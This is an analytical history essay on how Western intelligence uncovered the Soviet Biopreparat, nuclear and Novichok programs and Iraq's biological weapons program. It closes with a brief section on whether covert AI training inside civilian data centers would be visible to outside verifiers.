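In the spring of 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an eight-part series by William Kucewicz on Soviet genetic engineering for weapons, drawing on the accounts of Soviet emigrants. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, the series claimed that the Soviet Union had set up three special laboratories in the previous decade under Yuri Ovchinnikov's direction, one in Moscow, one in Leningrad, and one at the Institute of Molecular Biology near Novosibirsk. The Institute of Molecular Biology was the open name of Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute. Newspaper readers could therefore have learned about one of Biopreparat's most important weapons institutes five years before Pasechnik defected.

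Other parts of the series were easier to attack. Kucewicz relied on published Soviet research on cobra and scorpion venoms, which he took to be the public part of a secret program. One critic wrote to the newspaper that laboratories in many other countries were doing similar work. The objection was fair, since no one could tell from published venom research whether it belonged to a weapons program or was ordinary biochemistry. The following January, Kucewicz (1985) added in *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain* that a few scientists still inside the Soviet Union had secretly warned a visiting Western colleague about the program. He did not name them, presumably to protect them, so readers could not check the story.

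American intelligence agencies had secretly reached a similar conclusion a few months before the series. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), a joint estimate on biological and chemical warfare (BCW), stated their belief that the Soviet Union had a program to develop new agents with genetic engineering. The CIA removed the reasons for this belief before releasing the paper. The analysts were pessimistic about proving anything, because such a program would not necessarily need recognizable factories or storage sites, and even inspectors on the spot might not detect banned work in time. They wrote that scientific evidence alone could hardly distinguish weapons research from drug development, so much would depend on establishing intent.

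By 1985 the analysts had a better idea of how the program worked. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an interagency memorandum, described research "reportedly" going on in secret establishments across the country, which would keep only small quantities of each organism. In a crisis the establishments would send these to chosen plants of the Microbiological Industry, which normally made civilian goods and could switch production in days or weeks. The analysts noted that this arrangement differed from their picture of the traditional program. The word "reportedly" suggests that at least part of the account came from an informant.

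This was a good description of Biopreparat's reserve factories. "Microbiological Industry" meant Glavmikrobioprom, Biopreparat's formal parent. In an annex on civilian biotechnology, the analysts wrote that a council under Ovchinnikov coordinated the research of Glavmikrobioprom and other bodies. The document therefore named both the parent organization and the program's scientific patron, and it described the wartime production plan.

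The released text of the pre-1989 estimates does not name Biopreparat as the organization responsible. However, the CIA removed most of both papers before releasing them in 2015, so the name may be in the missing pages. The name was probably not hard to find, because Biopreparat sold real products, but the released text does not show anyone connecting it with weapons.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet gave the public a more dated picture. It assigned the production sites to the Ministry of Defense and much of the responsibility for the weapons to the army's Chemical Troops, which had some 45,000 personnel in the ground forces alone. It described the microbiological industry as a supplier of vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines "for legitimate use". It noted that Moscow had made a biotechnology industry a top priority in 1974, but did not mention that Biopreparat was founded that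 year. The agency may have known more than it published, because it had helped coordinate the secret 1985 memorandum.

Christopher Davis, who joined the Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, is the best witness to British thinking. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for American television, he said that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, a view they had to defend against academic critics. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" and "a little bit of flesh here and there", he said, but lacked detail about the weapons themselves. He was speaking from memory after the event, but his account agrees with the American papers.

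### The last denials before the defection

Soviet diplomats were meanwhile offering more openness about the military side. At a conference on the treaty in 1986, the Soviet ambassador said that his country possessed no biological weapons and did no research to produce them. The conference agreed that states should exchange information about certain laboratories every year. In October 1987 the Soviet Union declared five, all under the Ministry of Defense. One was at Sverdlovsk, and according to the American booklet, Moscow had never acknowledged its existence. Leitenberg credits the Soviet declaration of 1989 and Pasechnik's disclosures with exposing the second, nominally civilian system. But a list of laboratories could not by itself show that they were working on weapons.

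A visit just before Pasechnik's defection suggests how little outsiders could learn as guests. On 6 October 1989, a group from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had headed until his death. The next day the Americans, led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, went to the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, which ran one of the five declared laboratories. Pasechnik's institute was in the same city. About three weeks later, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum.

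### What Pasechnik told the British

Davis and his superior saw one of the first reports of what Pasechnik was saying. Davis recalled that his heart sank because the report indicated a strategic program, one meant to decide a whole war by attacking the enemy's homeland. Until then, specialists had argued over whether any Soviet biological weapons were for that purpose or for the battlefield.

The debriefing lasted months, and the British brought in the Americans early. Pasechnik described a large and expensive network that had run continuously since the early 1970s. According to Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he said the network employed several thousand scientists and technicians behind a supposedly commercial organization called Biopreparat, and that they were trying, among other things, to make plague harder to treat. Much of this confirmed what British intelligence already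 suspected. The main new information was Biopreparat's role and the scale of its work.

Pasechnik knew his own institute best, so his account left gaps elsewhere. A 1992 American intelligence report cited by Leitenberg listed 16 known and suspected weapons facilities, up from the nine analysts had previously identified, and the number soon rose to 20. Late in 1994 the Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated the workforce at between 6,500 and 25,000. Leitenberg thought such a wide range meant that analysts did not really know what each site was doing.

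The date the deception began is uncertain. Leitenberg's 1996 account, based partly on interviews with American, British and Russian officials, dates the decision to use Biopreparat as a cover to 1980, some years after its creation. If so, the deception lasted nine years rather than fifteen. But the secret decree of 1973 and the military men who ran Biopreparat from the beginning make it more likely that it was a cover from its creation.

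### What the Kremlin decided to admit

Soviet leaders discussed what to do with the program well before anyone confronted them. Leitenberg testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that Politburo papers first mention the "Special Problems", their euphemism for it, in November 1986. The proposal then was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. In July 1989 Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, was still recommending biological weapons to a Politburo commission as a cheap alternative to nuclear ones, and destruction apparently did not begin until late that year.

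After the defection, officials expected questions, and internal papers published by the National Security Archive show them arguing over how to answer. A draft memorandum dated 19 December 1989 noted a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 5 January 1990, the Foreign Ministry tried to loosen this position slightly. It sent 15 people a draft resolution under which Moscow would tell Western governments that the accident was under investigation and offer to exchange some information.

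Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all the earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The deputy foreign minister responsible, Viktor Karpov, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members complained that he should not have circulated the draft. Yazov's argument shows that the old denials had become a reason for new ones, because anyone who admitted part of the truth in 1990 would also have had to explain fifteen years of false statements.

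On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Leitenberg's testimony dates it to mid-March, but the Soviet papers support the May date. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes of the meeting. The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent him a letter about the program. The letter gave a very selective history, and the Archive takes it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their own president.

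Western leaders then raised the matter repeatedly:

- On 17 May Secretary of State James Baker handed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper in the back of a limousine, on a sightseeing trip to the monastery town of Zagorsk. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be so but would check. One of the five declared military laboratories was in Zagorsk.
- On 2 June President Bush discussed the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David.
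- On 8 June Prime Minister Thatcher told Gorbachev of her grave concern. He replied that there were apparently facilities working in the field, "but not quite in this direction".
- In July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper.

On 27 and 30 July officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer. His talking points for a meeting with Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs Shevardnadze alluded to an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying is always unproductive.

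The Archive considers Gorbachev's part in the program before Zaikov's letter unclear. Leitenberg said in his testimony that the Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program while denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. He also said that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev. Both claims can be true, because Gorbachev could have known that the program existed and still received a false account of its size and history.

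### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, a small American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites over two weeks in January 1991. One was in Leningrad, two were south of Moscow, and the fourth was Vector, near Novosibirsk. The defection had given their hosts more than a year to prepare. According to a 1992 Russian newspaper account summarized by Leitenberg, managers removed special equipment from the mothballed production shops, destroyed some of it and stored the rest elsewhere.

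The hosts also controlled the visits. Davis, who was on the team, said everything was "clean and sparkling". Long speeches used up the limited time. The visitors could not make videos, and the hosts took any photographs the visitors wanted. When the hosts could not explain something as pharmaceutical work, they called it defensive, the second cover story Biopreparat had kept ready for years.

The Soviet hosts had more trouble explaining the buildings. At Obolensk the team came to a large steel chamber with no light inside. The hosts said that the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a small flashlight, a Soviet official seized Davis's hand and held on, apparently thinking the flashlight was a secret sampling device. He let go only after some minutes, with an interpreter's help. The steel on the inner side of the door was badly dented, which Davis took as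 a sign of tests with explosives. His hosts told him that workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit well.

At Vector, the hosts brought up cloning the DNA of a type of smallpox virus. The Soviet Union was supposed to keep its smallpox samples in Moscow under an arrangement with the World Health Organization. The visitors asked whether there was any smallpox on the site, and the hosts said no. The tour then stopped for an hour or more, and Davis believed the hosts were telephoning their superiors to ask what to say next.

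Edward Lacey, who led the American side, told Washington that the team saw many empty laboratories and "women washing beakers and bottles", but few senior scientists, *Newsweek* reported in *Planning a plague* (February 1993). With expensive test chambers and so few senior scientists at work, the institute did not look like a busy drug laboratory.

The visitors found no weapons but went home more suspicious than before. Their experience only partly supports the pessimistic 1984 estimate. The analysts were right that a host could offer a civilian or defensive explanation for almost anything. But a few specialists with restricted access still formed a strong opinion in two weeks, chiefly because Pasechnik had told the British what the institutes did, so the visitors knew what to ask about.

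The Soviet government admitted nothing, and in September 1991, just after the failed coup against him, Gorbachev was still denying the program to British Prime Minister John Major.

### Alibek's disclosures and Yeltsin's admission

When Ken Alibek reached the United States in 1992, he could describe much more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had, because he had run one of its largest production sites before moving to headquarters. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview under his original name, he said that two main directorates had developed and manufactured the weapons and that the Ministry of Defense stored them at its own sites. Visitors could therefore have searched Biopreparat's institutes thoroughly without finding a stockpile.

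Historians use Alibek's account with care. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports a talk in which Leitenberg said that Alibek had been right about some things and wrong about others. The main disputed claim was that the Soviet Union had armed its largest long-range missiles with biological agents. Leitenberg thought engineers had worked on the idea and dropped it, and he told the House that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the United States, except for Alaska and not the rest of the continent. This also casts doubt on the strategic purpose that had so alarmed Davis in 1989, though Europe would still have had reason to worry.

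In a speech in January 1992, shortly before a trip to see Bush, President Boris Yeltsin admitted "a lag in implementing" the Biological Weapons Convention. The phrase understated the violations, which dated from the day the treaty came into force. American pressure strongly influenced the timing of the admission. Under a law passed by Congress, Russia could receive American money for destroying its strategic weapons only if the US president certified that Russia was committed to complying with arms control agreements. In April Yeltsin issued a decree banning any biological work that violated the treaty.

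Russian readers learned about Biopreparat before most Western ones. On 30 April 1992 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* described the organization's military managers, main institutes and mothballed production lines. British officials had known most of this for two years but had not made it public. *The Spectator* (January 1993) published the first interview with Pasechnik and noted that his name had never appeared in the British press.

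| What was hidden | First suspicion | Firm identification | Public exposure | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons work after the treaty | 1975 | Mid-1980s, with inside evidence from 1989 | 1992 | January 1992 |
| Biopreparat's part in it | Individual sites from the mid-1970s, the general arrangement by 1985 | Late 1989 or early 1990 | April 1992 in Russia, early 1993 in Britain and the United States | During 1992 |

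The last entry in the table is approximate. Leitenberg quotes Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, as calling Biopreparat "one of the best-guarded secrets in the old Soviet Union". At the end of 1992, his ministry was still saying it knew nothing about Biopreparat's operations.

### The institutes that stayed closed

More defectors reported that secret work continued after Yeltsin's decrees. In September 1992 the American and British governments got Russia to agree to mutual visits in a joint statement. Western teams saw more of the civilian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found, in a phrase Leitenberg quotes, a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". Western programs later paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, which gave outsiders regular access to them.

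Biopreparat, which had passed as a civilian agency, eventually received foreign visitors, but the openly military institutes never did. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits that August, but they did not take place, and the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 Leitenberg told the House that the three main military laboratories were still closed and that outsiders could not tell whether they had stopped weapons work.

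Russian officials had begun to retreat from the admission almost at once. In September 1992 General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of ending the program, said that remnants of it had survived until 1991. The same year, the General Staff directorate responsible for biological defense claimed that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975. In April 1994, after Russian inspectors visited the American drug company Pfizer under the new agreement, Radio Moscow accused it of making biological weapons, almost the same charge Biopreparat had faced.

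*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says Russia now officially denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. Russian law now makes it a crime to reveal information about the program, according to FAS.

### Why did identification take so long?

The deception lasted partly because biological weapons sites are hard to identify. Smithson writes that they have few external features that a satellite can detect, and that telling peaceful from military work is barely easier inside the building. Analysts had found the nuclear plants through their size and demand for electricity, but they had much less to look for at a microbiology institute.

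Biopreparat's real products made this problem worse. The CIA's papers of 1984 and 1985 show that its analysts understood this kind of disguise well. They could describe it in general terms but could not prove that a particular plant was using it.

Western assumptions also did some harm, though more in the 1970s than later. Leitenberg recalls that most arms control specialists thought the treaty had ended the threat of biological warfare. Governments closed intelligence desks and moved experts to other work. In 1979 a senior British official described the threat as nebulous. Davis also blames a popular belief that President Nixon had given up the American weapons because they did not work, and that the Russians would therefore not want them. Davis considers the American program to have been highly successful. These beliefs made it harder for analysts to be heard, but they do not explain why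 analysts who were already convinced in 1984 had still not identified Biopreparat.

The lack of a good witness better explains why the deception lasted so long. No senior member of the program escaped before 1989, according to Smithson, and only a handful of its most trusted scientists could travel abroad. A junior defector would have known little beyond his own laboratory. Emigrants who had worked in ordinary Soviet science could pass on rumors and sometimes the name of an institute. When an institute director defected, the British learned within months what they had not learned from satellites and journals in fifteen years.

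Political caution mattered mostly after the defection. Bush did not raise the new information with Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. A senior American official told *Newsweek* that the highest levels of the Soviet government were lying while Washington was trying to conclude START, the treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The American and British governments decided to "go slow". They also wanted Gorbachev to survive as leader and needed his cooperation on German reunification.

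In Wellerstein's notes, Leitenberg calls it "terrible" that Bush avoided confronting Gorbachev despite having intelligence that Gorbachev was lying. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg counted as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet side, which makes Bush look less passive. Bush seems to have raised the issue without being willing to risk anything for it. It is hard to say whether more pressure would have worked. Yeltsin was much weaker, needed American money and admitted the violation, yet he did not get the military laboratories opened.

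Leitenberg and Zilinskas also judge Western intelligence harshly. In passages that FAS quotes, they call the information from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that from the 1980s "a little less meager and of better quality". They acknowledge that an unknown number of reports were still secret and unavailable to them. When an interviewer suggested to Davis that "we had no idea", he replied that this was not true.

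Evidence released since Leitenberg and Zilinskas published their book in 2012 supports Davis to some extent. The available version of the 1985 memorandum, released in January 2015, shows that its analysts understood that secret institutes would do the research and civilian plants the production, four years before Pasechnik confirmed it.

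## Why did some covers last longer than others?

Foreign governments took longest to see through Biopreparat's cover, while Sredmash went longest without an official admission. Post box institutes have no common history, so their row in the table lists the most reliably dated examples.

| Cover | First suspicion | Firm identification | Public exposure | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post box institutes | 1946 for the Elektrostal uranium plant, by 1948 for the missile institute NII-88 | About late 1947 for Elektrostal, by 1960 for NII-88 | 1954 for Obninsk, 1984 for the Leningrad microelectronics bureau | Probably 1989–91 for most |
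| Sredmash | July 1953 | Probably mid-1950s | By 1986 at the latest | 1989 |
| Biopreparat | Individual sites from the mid-1970s, the general arrangement by 1985 | Late 1989 or early 1990 | April 1992 in Russia, early 1993 in the West | During 1992 |

The best measure of how long a cover lasted is the time it took foreign intelligence agencies to firmly identify the weapons work behind it. Official admissions are less useful because nearly all of them came between 1989 and 1992, although the covers dated from different decades. Their timing reflects the end of Soviet censorship, and then of the Soviet state, more than the quality of any cover. Public exposure is not much better, because agencies that identified a site usually kept quiet about it. American analysts probably connected Sredmash with nuclear weapons within two or three years of its creation, but Biopreparat's cover lasted about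 fifteen years.

Five factors could explain the difference: how much outsiders could see, whether the civilian work was real, how many insiders could reach foreigners, whether inspectors had a right to enter, and how ready foreigners were to believe the cover story. Biopreparat had an advantage in almost all of them, so the Soviet covers alone cannot show which mattered most. Two other programs help to separate these factors. United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program among civilian plants, and Russian chemists themselves exposed the Soviet nerve agent program.

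### What outsiders could see

The best evidence that physical signatures such as electricity use matter comes from Novouralsk, where American analysts identified the diffusion plant but missed the centrifuges, which used far less electricity. The plant and the centrifuges shared a site, a ministry and security rules. The comparison is imperfect because returning German scientists helped the analysts with the diffusion plant.

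The same contrast appears in nuclear programs generally. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that making plutonium or enriched uranium produces detectable emissions or requires large buildings, while a state can assemble the weapon itself in small laboratories. Foreign monitors have therefore concentrated on the material. No stage of making biological weapons is as hard to hide as producing plutonium or enriched uranium.

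Iraq offers an unusually direct test of how much analysts could see of a biological weapons program. Saddam Hussein's government restarted its program in 1983, with about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western analysts chose bombing targets by looking for fences, guard towers, air defense batteries and large air-handling systems. Smithson compares their choices with what UN inspectors later found.

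| Site | Analysts' view before the war | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak and Al Taji | Biological weapons sites | Biological weapons sites |
| Al Muthanna | Chemical weapons plant | Chemical weapons plant that also did biological research, testing and filling |
| Al Hakam | Not identified as a biological weapons plant | Plant built to produce biological agents |
| Al Daura | Civilian vaccine plant | Vaccine plant that switched to making botulinum toxin in 1990 |
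| Al Kindi and Al Latifayah | Biological agent production | No agent production |
| Abu Ghraib infant milk plant | Treated as a target and destroyed | No part in the program |

Allied aircraft also hit 19 storage bunkers, but none of the places where Iraq had hidden its filled bombs and warheads. Al Hakam and Al Daura came through the war undamaged.

Analysts misjudged Al Daura because it showed few outward signs of weapons work, with light security and a known civilian purpose. But Al Hakam stood alone in the desert behind heavy security, and its layout was much like that of Al Muthanna, which the analysts already knew. They could see these signs but did not recognize what they meant.

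### Whether the civilian work was real

Real civilian work hides a weapons program mainly when both use the same equipment. The missile center at Dnepropetrovsk also made tractors, but the CIA still learned that it made missiles, because tractor production didn't explain a missile assembly hall. A biological weapons program is easier to hide in a vaccine plant, because vaccine production also uses fermenters.

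Al Hakam acquired its civilian business only in April 1991, after the Gulf War, when Saddam approved converting the plant to make a biological pesticide and single-cell protein, a food product grown from microbes. From 1992 to 1996 it produced roughly 40 tons of pesticide a year. Iraqi farmers disliked the pesticide because they had to sprinkle it by hand on each plant. A company that depended on sales would presumably have changed the product. Biopreparat made medicines that people needed and sold some of them abroad, so its civilian business was more convincing when questioned.

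Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence agencies had tracked foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He used archives and documents that he had asked governments to declassify, and summarized his results for the political science site Good Authority in 2018. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the German agencies' estimates were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

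Bollfrass found more errors in estimates of large, complex programs and of countries that also produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information on the larger programs did not seem to solve the problem. One would expect this pattern if civilian reactors help hide military work. But his summary doesn't give the number of estimates he scored or his scoring rules, and a large program is harder to assess even if nobody is hiding anything. His best-known example of failure is Israel, which has no nuclear power stations. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, he writes that the CIA missed the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona and that other agencies did worse.

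A more transparent study, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), suggests the opposite about nuclear energy. It covers 199 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct, meaning that they gave odds above 50 percent to something that then happened or below 50 percent to something that did not. The rate rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent by 1960, which the study attributes to analysts learning from their early mistakes.

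According to the study's *Online Appendix*, assessments of countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction were about ten percentage points more likely to be correct, after allowing for other differences between countries. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. It also covers assessments of what governments wanted, while much of Bollfrass's summary is about how far their programs had progressed. A civilian reactor might easily disguise progress without making a government's wishes harder to judge. Still, the two studies together only weakly support the idea that civilian nuclear power has misled foreign analysts, and the case for real civilian work as a cover rests mostly on biology.

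### Whether insiders could talk to foreigners

A secret shared by more people does not necessarily come out sooner. The Soviet biological program had about 130 times as many workers as Iraq's, yet both stayed hidden for more than a decade.

Contact with foreigners affected how long a cover lasted more than numbers did, but the Iraqi case shows that it was not the only factor. The Iraqi program attracted good graduates in the 1970s by offering them study and travel abroad. Rihab Taha, who led the biological research, had a British doctorate. In August 1988 two of the program's scientists attended a British conference on anthrax, hoping to meet people from Britain's biological defense institute. The Soviet program would have allowed only a handful of trusted scientists to make such a trip.

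These Iraqis could talk to foreigners but had strong reasons not to. In late summer 1991, Taha made scientists at two sites sign a document accepting that they would be executed if they revealed the program's progress. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had directed the whole effort, fled to Jordan in August 1995 with some of its secrets. He returned six months later and was summarily executed.

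Soviet scientists at home had nobody to tell about the covers. The insiders who did most to expose them could speak and then stay out of reach of the Soviet authorities. The German scientists went home with their knowledge, and Pasechnik sought asylum while he was in Paris.

Once censorship ended, scientists could expose a program without leaving the country. The State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology (GosNIIOKhT) in Moscow had developed nerve agents under a public name that accurately described a field of chemistry. Vil Mirzayanov joined the institute in 1965. According to the Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, he headed its department for countering foreign technical intelligence, so part of his job was to keep foreigners from detecting its work.

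Mirzayanov began speaking out in 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in the weekly *Moscow News*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the newspaper had described a new agent "significantly" more effective than VX, until then the deadliest nerve agent, and had said that industrial quantities had been produced. Mirzayanov also gave an interview to the *Baltimore Sun*. The agents became known by their code name, Novichok.

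Security officers detained both men in October. The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested For Article* quotes the Security Ministry's complaint that the article had disclosed information "which constitute a state secret", which came close to confirming the article's claims. They released Fyodorov after a day and Mirzayanov on 3 November, but Mirzayanov's prosecution continued. The Independent later noted that nobody had denied the claims.

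Of the five explanations, access to insiders best fits the timing of the exposures. GosNIIOKhT had employed people like Mirzayanov for decades, but a chemist could now get his article printed in a newspaper and survive the consequences. The institute's buildings had not become easier to recognize, and no inspector had been inside.

### Whether inspectors could enter

Iraq is the main evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological program without relying on a defector. The Iraqis had destroyed their biological weapons in 1991, cleaned up the plants, hidden documents and prepared cover stories. At the first inspection they handed over a list of pathogens and 75 small containers of seed cultures. Some inspectors could already tell that the Iraqis were not telling the truth, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological agents. Al Hakam was destroyed the next year.

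The inspectors could ask about Iraq's purchases. In 1988 a British company, Oxoid, sold about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria grow, to Iraq's Ministry of Health, and Taha's group received it. The order was plausible because hospitals use growth media to test samples from patients, but 40 tons is a lot for that purpose. The seller could know how much Iraq had bought, but only someone inside the country could check whether it had reached the hospitals.

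The inspectors also made the photographs more useful. The United States gave the inspectors satellite images and flew U-2 aircraft over sites they selected. At first, American photo interpreters objected when findings on the ground contradicted their analysis. Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN commission, arranged for inspectors and interpreters to go through the images together, and the interpretations improved.

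Western experts had a much weaker position in the Soviet Union and Russia. They visited seven civilian sites between 1991 and 1994. Smithson writes that the Politburo approved a plan to invite them only to thoroughly cleaned facilities, and that Gorbachev specified in a separate document that weapons work should resume after the visits. The experts still left suspicious, but they could not demand further visits on their own authority. Smithson blames the American and British governments for applying too little pressure afterward.

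Inspectors in Iraq had their powers because Iraq had lost a war, and few governments hiding a program will have lost one. Ordinary inspections are more limited. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, and Allison and Herzog note that these inspections largely missed its secret nuclear program. The agency later gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them.

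Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence. He argues that even an inspector who only checks the accounts at open sites makes secret work much harder to conceal. This is plausible, but governments that accept strict inspections may also have less to hide, which would make them easier to judge. In the 2021 study, American nuclear cooperation agreements, which came with safeguards, had no clear effect on the accuracy of American assessments. But such agreements are a crude measure of how strict the inspections were, so this result does not refute Bollfrass.

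No treaty gave outsiders the right to enter GosNIIOKhT. The Independent pointed out that the research would have broken promises by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but no international agreement. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical and biological disarmament, told a reporter, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules," according to the NZ Herald. Mirzayanov at first criticized the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, but changed his mind. FAS's *Mirzayanov Expresses Strong Support* quotes his letter to an American senator, in which he said his knowledge of the Russian chemical weapons complex had convinced him that the treaty was the right way to ban such weapons.

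### Whether foreigners believed the legend

Foreign analysts rarely accepted a Soviet legend outright, but more often doubted that anyone would want to do what the evidence suggested. Captured German files called Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea a biological test site, and American photographs from 1957 showed a military installation there. Yet a 1965 intelligence report declined to classify it as a biological test site because the test grids were small and did not look like American ones, the airstrip was basic, and an inhabited island was three miles away. The analysts apparently assumed that Soviet officers would build a test site much as Americans would and keep it a safer distance from civilians.

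Similar assumptions persisted after the defections. When Alibek described strains engineered to resist medicines, a senior American scientist called the idea "sheer fantasy". Alibek's other questioners could not see why anyone would make a deadly virus deadlier. Intelligence officials did not interview Serguei Popov, another leading weapons scientist, until eight years after he reached the United States, and they then asked little about his own work. American specialists reacted similarly to the GosNIIOKhT disclosures. In a 1992 newspaper report reposted by Lowry (2018), one said the United States had "never thought we would need a more toxic agent".

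Some of these beliefs had once been reasonable. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons. Smithson calls this far off the mark, but according to Domaradskij, the Soviet command was considering closing the program at the time. The judgment became badly wrong when the program expanded a few years later.

Disbelief explains why governments underestimated how advanced the Soviet work was, but it explains much less about how long Biopreparat lasted, because American analysts already believed in the program by 1984. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, thought the decade's estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". He may have been right about the evidence, even though their conclusion was correct.

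Analysts can also be too ready to disbelieve a denial. In 2002, when UN inspectors were no longer in Iraq, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological program was active and larger than before 1991. Their claim about mobile production units relied on a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no active program. Pasechnik had also been a lone source with a startling story, but Western experts could visit his institute and others to check what he had said.

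Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, suggests that Iraq in 2002 was not typical. He examined American, British and West German assessments of the nuclear intentions of India and Argentina and found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. More information about intentions did not in itself make their assessments more accurate.

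### Which warning signs carry over?

Smithson's comparison suggests that some signs that gave one program away would not have exposed another. Unnecessarily strict containment made visitors to Soviet institutes suspicious, but Iraqi workers produced deadly agents in buildings with no physical containment, which the inspectors could hardly believe. Military logic was also an unreliable guide, since Iraq put aflatoxin in some of its weapons even though the poison can take decades to cause cancer. Smithson concludes that analysts should not expect a secret program to have modern equipment, run efficiently or make military sense, and should not assume that its leaders share their ethical limits.

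She considers a government's past behavior more informative. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran and its own citizens was a reason to look for biological ones. She also notes that the Soviet Union and Iraq were authoritarian, as are Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, the four countries that still cause concern. Authoritarian rule is a weak warning sign, since many authoritarian states have no known biological weapons program, and Britain, Canada, France and the United States all once had one.

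When some of Popov's former colleagues published only a few "lousy, lousy papers", he took it as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. A lack of money could also explain the papers, because Russian laboratories lost much of their funding in the 1990s. Smithson's most practical suggestion is that intelligence agencies should talk regularly to people who enter biological plants for other reasons, such as equipment installers and safety experts, and to former inspectors who know how a site looks from the ground.

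### The covers nobody broke

There are too few cases to show which of the five explanations are right, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a government that forbids scientists to travel usually keeps inspectors out as well. Comparisons within a program, such as between the two enrichment methods at Novouralsk, are more informative than comparisons between programs because fewer things differ.

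A larger problem is that historians can study only the covers that eventually failed. If no defector, archive or inspector ever revealed a Soviet organization's work, that organization would be missing from the table, and its methods may have been better than any described here. Fifteen years is therefore the longest time among covers known to have failed, and is weak evidence of how long a cover can last. The missing cases could also distort the explanations. Insiders may look so important partly because programs without a talkative insider remained unknown.

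The statistical studies share this weakness. They count an agency's report of no weapons program as correct if no program ever came to light, even if one existed. This makes the agencies look more accurate than they were. The error is probably small for nuclear weapons, which are hard to hide for decades, but it could be much larger for biological weapons. Smithson's check of the 1991 bombing targets partly avoids the problem, because inspectors spent years searching Iraq and found sites that the analysts had missed. Nobody has searched Russia's three main military biological laboratories in this way.

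## How visible would dangerous AI work be inside civilian research?

Outsiders could probably find the site of a very large AI training run, but not learn its purpose. They probably could not see most AI research at all. Developers train models by running calculations on specialized chips, and the biggest runs can use as much electricity as a small city. An experiment with a new training method may need only one server. These conclusions rest mostly on estimates of how much computing and electricity AI work needs, because no covert AI project is as well documented as Biopreparat.

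### Civilian equipment on an industrial scale

AI resembles biology in that the same equipment can serve civilian or dangerous work, as Biopreparat's fermenters could. A developer can use the same chips to train a model that reads medical scans or one that breaks into computer networks, and the same engineers could do both jobs with much the same methods. An analyst who finds a data center also cannot assume that it is full of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to other kinds of computing.

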